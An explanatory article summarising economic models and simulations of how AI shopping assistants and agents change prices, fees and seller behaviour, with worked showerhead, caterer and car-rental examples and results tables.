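Economic models mostly predict that prices fall when AI makes it easier to find and compare sellers. In some cases, they predict that prices rise because sellers change what they charge once they know that shoppers use AI. These predictions come from equations and simulations, so each depends heavily on its assumptions.

### Cheaper search and better search

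The simple expectation is that AI agents will lower prices by making it easier to compare shops. If visiting another shop takes time, someone who finds a showerhead at $60 may never discover the same one at $50, so the first shop can keep charging $60. An agent can check every shop with almost no effort, so sellers have to cut their prices.

*Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models shoppers who check sellers one at a time, guided by earlier customers' experiences, while sellers set their own prices. If the only initial change is that checking a seller takes less time or effort, shoppers end up at least as well off on average, even after sellers respond. The paper proves this only for markets where the sellers that shoppers still consider are all equally good and equally likely to suit them.

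A search that reveals more about each seller can instead raise prices. Lucier and colleagues use the example of hiring a caterer. A website shows the type of food, but an agent can also ask whether the menu suits a guest's allergy. Suppose a caterer has three rivals, and each would pass a customer's website check 80% of the time. All three would fail for fewer than 1% of customers. If the agent's questions cut each rival's pass rate to 30%, all three would fail for 34% of customers. The caterer can't see which customers have no alternative, but it knows there are more of them, so it can charge more.

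The customer avoids caterers who would have ruined the party, but the higher price can outweigh that benefit. Lucier and colleagues prove that such markets are possible, but not how common they are. Researchers could use logs of agents' enquiries to help find out, by counting how many sellers remain after the questions and checking whether prices are higher where fewer remain.

### Three showerheads and one shop

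The model by Guo and colleagues adds a platform that earns commission and shoppers who make mistakes. Three sellers each offer one product. A has the highest quality, B is in the middle and C has the lowest. The platform stocks two of the products, and without AI its shoppers see only those two.

The AI can also reach the third product. It knows exactly how much each shopper will pay for quality and ranks the products honestly. Under assistance, it shows the shopper the best two, and under delegation, it picks the best one. Production costs nothing, and each seller charges everyone the same price, which it sets knowing how shoppers and the AI will choose.

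When people compare two products, they pay most attention to whichever attribute differs more in proportion and give the other too little weight. If one showerhead costs twice as much as another but is only 50% better, shoppers focus on price and give less weight to quality. At the prices sellers choose in this model, shoppers always focus on price.

Some numbers show how the model works. Suppose the qualities of A, B and C are 10, 6 and 5. Shoppers value a point of quality at anything from $0 to $30, spread evenly, and give quality 70% of its proper weight when price stands out. The platform takes a 15% commission. Guo and colleagues' formulas then produce these results:

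| Situation | Price of A | Price of B | Price of C | Commission per 1,000 shoppers | Average shopper's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, platform stocks A and C | $60.00 | not seen | $15.00 | $5,786 | $96 |
| No AI, platform stocks A and B | $49.41 | $14.82 | not seen | $5,014 | $105 |
| Assistant, platform stocks A and B | $44.68 | $5.36 | $2.23 | $3,822 | $111 |
| Agent, platform stocks A and B | $63.83 | $7.66 | $3.19 | $5,459 | $100 |

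A shopper's gain is what the product is worth to that person minus its price.

In this example, the assistant lowers every price because it brings in a third competitor. The agent lowers the prices of B and C but raises the price of A, the best product. Unlike a person, the agent gives quality its full weight, so A's seller can charge more for it.

Whether shoppers are better off with the agent depends on which products the platform stocked before. Prices with the agent are the same either way, since it can reach all three products. If the platform stocked A and C, the average shopper's gain rises from $96 to $100. But the 53% of shoppers who keep buying A pay $3.83 more than before, and the benefits go mainly to people who buy the cheaper products. If the platform stocked A and B, the average gain falls from $105 to $100.

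### When an assistant raises prices

An assistant can also raise prices, because B charges everyone the same amount. Suppose B can sell 100 showerheads at $40 to people who are comparing it with A. Cutting the price to $25 would win another 50 buyers from C, but 150 sales at $25 bring in $3,750, less than the $4,000 B had before. B therefore keeps its price at $40, and C keeps the bargain hunters. Because B competes less aggressively, A can charge more too.

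In the model, this happens only if A's quality is more than 25% above C's, shoppers underweight quality enough, and B's quality falls within a certain range. Both products then cost more, and the platform earns more, than if the platform stocked A and B without AI.

Shoppers often lose in these cases, but they can gain overall if B's quality is close to C's. People who switch from B to C then give up little quality, while those who switch to A gain a lot. Some people who previously bought nothing also buy C. This is the only way an assistant benefits both the platform and shoppers as a group.

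An agent can benefit both if the platform stocked A and C. The quality gap between them has to be wide enough that A's seller can charge much more once the agent gives quality its full weight. B has to be good enough to help shoppers, but not so good that it takes too many of A's customers.

### The right list and the wrong choice

Guo and colleagues also describe an "alignment paradox", in which an honest assistant leaves some shoppers worse off. For example, a shopper might value each point of quality at $1 but give quality only 60% of its proper weight when price stands out. Before AI, the shop offers products A and C. The assistant then shows A, now slightly cheaper, beside product B.

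| When | Product | Quality | Price | Gain as it seems to the shopper | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | A | 10 | $5.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| Before AI | C | 5 | $2.20 | $0.80 | $2.80 |
| With the assistant | A | 10 | $4.80 | $1.20 | $5.20 |
| With the assistant | B | 9 | $4.10 | $1.30 | $4.90 |

Price stands out in both comparisons because A costs 127% more than C but is only 100% better, and 17% more than B but only 11% better. The shopper, who used to buy A, now buys B and ends up 10 cents worse off, even though A is still on the list and has become cheaper. An agent facing the same prices would have bought A and gained $5.20.

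Those prices make the arithmetic easy, but sellers in the model would not set them. If B were nearly as good as A, competition would push A's price down so far that none of A's buyers would leave. The paradox occurs only if the difference in quality is bigger, as in the $60 example.

In this example, a shopper who values a point of quality at $13.80 buys A for $60 without AI and gains $78.00. The assistant's list shows A at $44.68 and B at $5.36, and misleads the shopper into picking B for a gain of $77.44, when A would have given $93.32. An agent would choose correctly, but sellers charge more when they face agents. At those prices, the best choice is B at $7.66, which gives a gain of only $75.14, so this shopper does worse with the agent than with the assistant.

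The paradox does little direct harm in this example. About 1.3% of shoppers are worse off with the assistant than without AI, and none loses more than $1.53. They lose far more by missing the gain from a cheaper A. Other qualities and weights could produce larger losses.

### What the platform would choose

Without AI, the platform prefers to stock A and C, because products that differ a lot compete less on price. With AI, it does best when it has an agent and stocks A and B, at least where the model gives stable prices. All three products then compete whichever two it stocks, so it wants a commission on the two that earn the most.

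In the $60 example, the platform earns $5,459 in commission per 1,000 shoppers with the agent and $3,822 with the assistant. It earns $5,786 without AI, so it would prefer shoppers to have neither, although in other cases it earns more with the agent.

The model leaves out advertising, which brings Amazon roughly $8 for every $100 of sales. If shoppers using an assistant still saw sponsored listings but the agent ignored them, the platform would earn 23% of sales through the assistant (about $5,860) instead of 15%, and would prefer the assistant to the agent. This may help explain why a platform would keep people looking at lists even if agents made better choices.

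The assistant and the agent would lead to different prices and purchases only if shoppers give quality too little weight. A shop could test whether they do by randomly showing the same showerhead beside different rivals and counting how often people switch to a worse deal. Researchers could test the predictions about prices by comparing what sellers on Amazon charged before and after Amazon began showing outside products through Shop Direct.

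### People without an assistant

Guo and colleagues assume that everyone has the AI, but for years only some people will have an assistant. Many sellers advertise a low price and earn the money back through fees. If assistants help their users avoid a fee, sellers may raise the advertised price for everyone, and people without an assistant would then pay both the higher price and the fee.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, tested this in a simulated car-rental market. Language models played the 200 renters, their assistants and six rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80. They made up the difference with a refuelling fee of up to $15, which renters could avoid only by filling the tank themselves, and a pre-selected extra of up to $12, which an assistant could cancel online.

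The market ran for eight periods without assistants, and then half the renters received one. Huang and Xiao compared the next 24 periods with two copies of the market, one without assistants and one in which the companies could not change their prices or terms. They did this for 30 markets. A simpler simulation, in which renters and companies followed fixed rules, had produced a forecast.

| Effect of assistants, per renter per day | Forecast | Simulated market |
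|---|---|---|
| Saving for people with an assistant | $5.60 | $8.70 |
| Rise in the advertised daily rate | $9.60 | $4.40 |
| Extra cost for people without an assistant | $3.60 | $0.38 |

The last figure could be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a saving of about $0.60 to a cost of about $1.30. The companies raised their daily rates but cut or dropped fees for everybody, so people without an assistant paid for the pre-selected extra less often. This roughly offset the higher rate.

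Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when companies could not respond and $8.70 when they could, so the companies took back about a third of the benefit. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from getting a car at all. Without an assistant, the simulated renters failed to book a car on about one day in six and had to spend $120 on taxis. Few real people would be so disorganised, so the $3.70 may not carry over to them.

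The small average effect on people without assistants is also uncertain. In the first ten markets, they paid $1.71 a day more, an increase that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. In the other twenty, they paid slightly less than before. The results also changed with the model that played the companies. When another family of models played every role, companies charged lower fees from the start, and people without assistants saved $4.70 a day.

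The result therefore depends on the assumption that companies will give up a fee once enough customers can avoid it. The renters may have made that more likely by opening the terms and conditions on 82.5% of days. But in a field study that Huang and Xiao cite, at most 1% of shoppers opened a software licence. Companies have more reason to keep their fees when customers never read the terms.

Companies could also make cancelling harder. Assistants cancelled the extra in time on 97% of rentals, compared with 36% for renters on their own. When customers had to cancel by telephone, the assistants' success rate fell to 13%. A company with such a rule could keep charging the fee to nearly everyone.

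Huang and Xiao cite a randomised experiment in a real online marketplace, in which a tool that showed the full price removed most of the overcharge from hidden fees. The experiment measured the benefit to the tool's users. Researchers could measure the effect on everyone else if a company launched an assistant in some cities before others. They would compare the total prices, including fees, that people without the assistant paid in the two groups of cities.

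### When everyone's agent makes the same mistake

Agents could also affect people who don't use them by making prices a less reliable guide to demand. Manufacturers normally take a rising price as a sign that people want more of a product, but Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that this sign could become misleading if many agents make the same mistakes.

Suppose 1,000 people are buying showerheads, and half prefer brand X and half brand Y. Their AI agents buy the wrong brand for one person in five. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 people who wanted X get Y and 100 who wanted Y get X. Each brand still sells about 500, so prices need not change, though about 200 people have the wrong showerhead. Now suppose everyone uses the same agent, which favours X and buys the wrong brand only for one in five of the people who want Y. X sells 600 and Y sells 400. X's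 maker can raise its price and expand its factory, although people's preferences haven't changed.

Hadfield and Koh set out two conditions that would together prevent this. The market must be so large that no single buyer affects the price, and the agents' mistakes must be independent and cancel out on average. The second condition looks doubtful when millions of people use one assistant, because *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that agents in its mock shop tended to favour the same products.

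Shoppers can also benefit when their agents all make the same mistake. Hadfield and Koh discuss a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' distorted choices push prices down so far that shoppers gain even after subtracting their losses from the mistakes. For example, a seller with no rivals might charge $60 for a showerhead that its customers value at $60. If their agents wrongly refuse to pay more than $50, the seller does better to charge $50 than to sell nothing, and every customer saves $10.

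The effect of an agent's mistake therefore depends on which feature it overweights. Overweighting price makes sellers compete harder, while overweighting a "best seller" label mainly benefits sellers who have the label.

Searching more widely also helps less when agents misunderstand the people they represent. In a model by Liang, described by Hadfield and Koh, AI "clones" search an unlimited number of possible partners on people's behalf, but represent each person slightly wrongly. When many traits matter, a person does better by meeting just two people directly than by using the clones. Shahidi and colleagues' house buyer, who cares about dozens of things, could face the same problem.

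Researchers could test whether agents' shared mistakes move prices by checking whether prices rise after a model update for the products the new model favours. An update changes what agents choose while shoppers' own tastes stay the same. Agents probably make too few purchases for the effect to show yet. Meanwhile, researchers could give the same requests to several companies' agents to see whether their mistakes cancel out or point the same way.

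### Rankings and sales pitches together

Platforms and sellers can also exploit biases that many agents share. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a marketplace with six sellers, one platform and one AI agent that bought for everyone. The platform decided how much to rank products by quality versus seller payments, and could award badges. Sellers decided how much to pay and how strongly to tailor their descriptions to what the agent responds to. The platform and sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, without communicating.

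| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in shoppers' gain |
|---|---|
| Platform only | down 27.0% |
| Sellers only | up 9.6% |
| Platform and sellers | down 37.1% |

Shoppers lose more than twice the 17.4% that the separate effects would add up to, because the platform's and sellers' tactics make each other more effective. When the platform ranks by quality, the best sellers appear at the top, and they can also afford the most persuasive descriptions because they make more on each sale. When it ranks by payment, low-quality sellers can buy the top places, where persuasive descriptions work best. The worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

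Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because the platform and the sellers harm shoppers together without an agreement. It differs from the better-known risk that rival sellers' pricing software learns to keep prices high. Hadfield and Koh cite evidence of that risk from German petrol stations. Competition law usually targets agreements or coordination between rivals, but here the platform and the sellers aren't rivals, and each just does what earns it the most.

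Having people check the agent's choices helped only partly, as shoppers who overrode half of those choices still lost 15.1%. But sellers' persuasion harmed shoppers only when payments alone decided the ranking. It still left them better off when payments counted for two-thirds of the ranking and quality for one-third.

The result depends on the agent giving much more weight to a product's position on the page than to the product itself. In Affonso's formula, the best product scores only 0.054 higher than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place on the page adds 1.3. If the two products had equally good positions, the agent would pick the best only about 6% more often than the worst.

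Real models give more weight to the product than Affonso's baseline agent does. In the ACES experiments, an extra 0.1 stars in a product's rating swayed GPT-4.1 almost as much as a place in the top row. When Affonso tested an agent that gave quality three times as much weight, the extra harm from the platform and sellers learning together fell from 19.7 percentage points to 10.6. With an unbiased agent, it fell to 0.7 points.

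Two other assumptions probably make the harm look larger. Sellers' prices follow a fixed formula, so a good seller that loses its place cannot win customers back by charging less. Shoppers also cannot switch to a better agent, and the platform loses nothing when they are disappointed.

A marketplace could test the central claim by randomly giving some agents a list sorted by quality and others a list sorted by sellers' payments, then comparing prices, ratings and returns. Marketplaces have little reason to publish the results of such a test. Outside researchers could run a version in a mock shop, with real AI models as buyers and people as sellers who are paid according to how much they sell.
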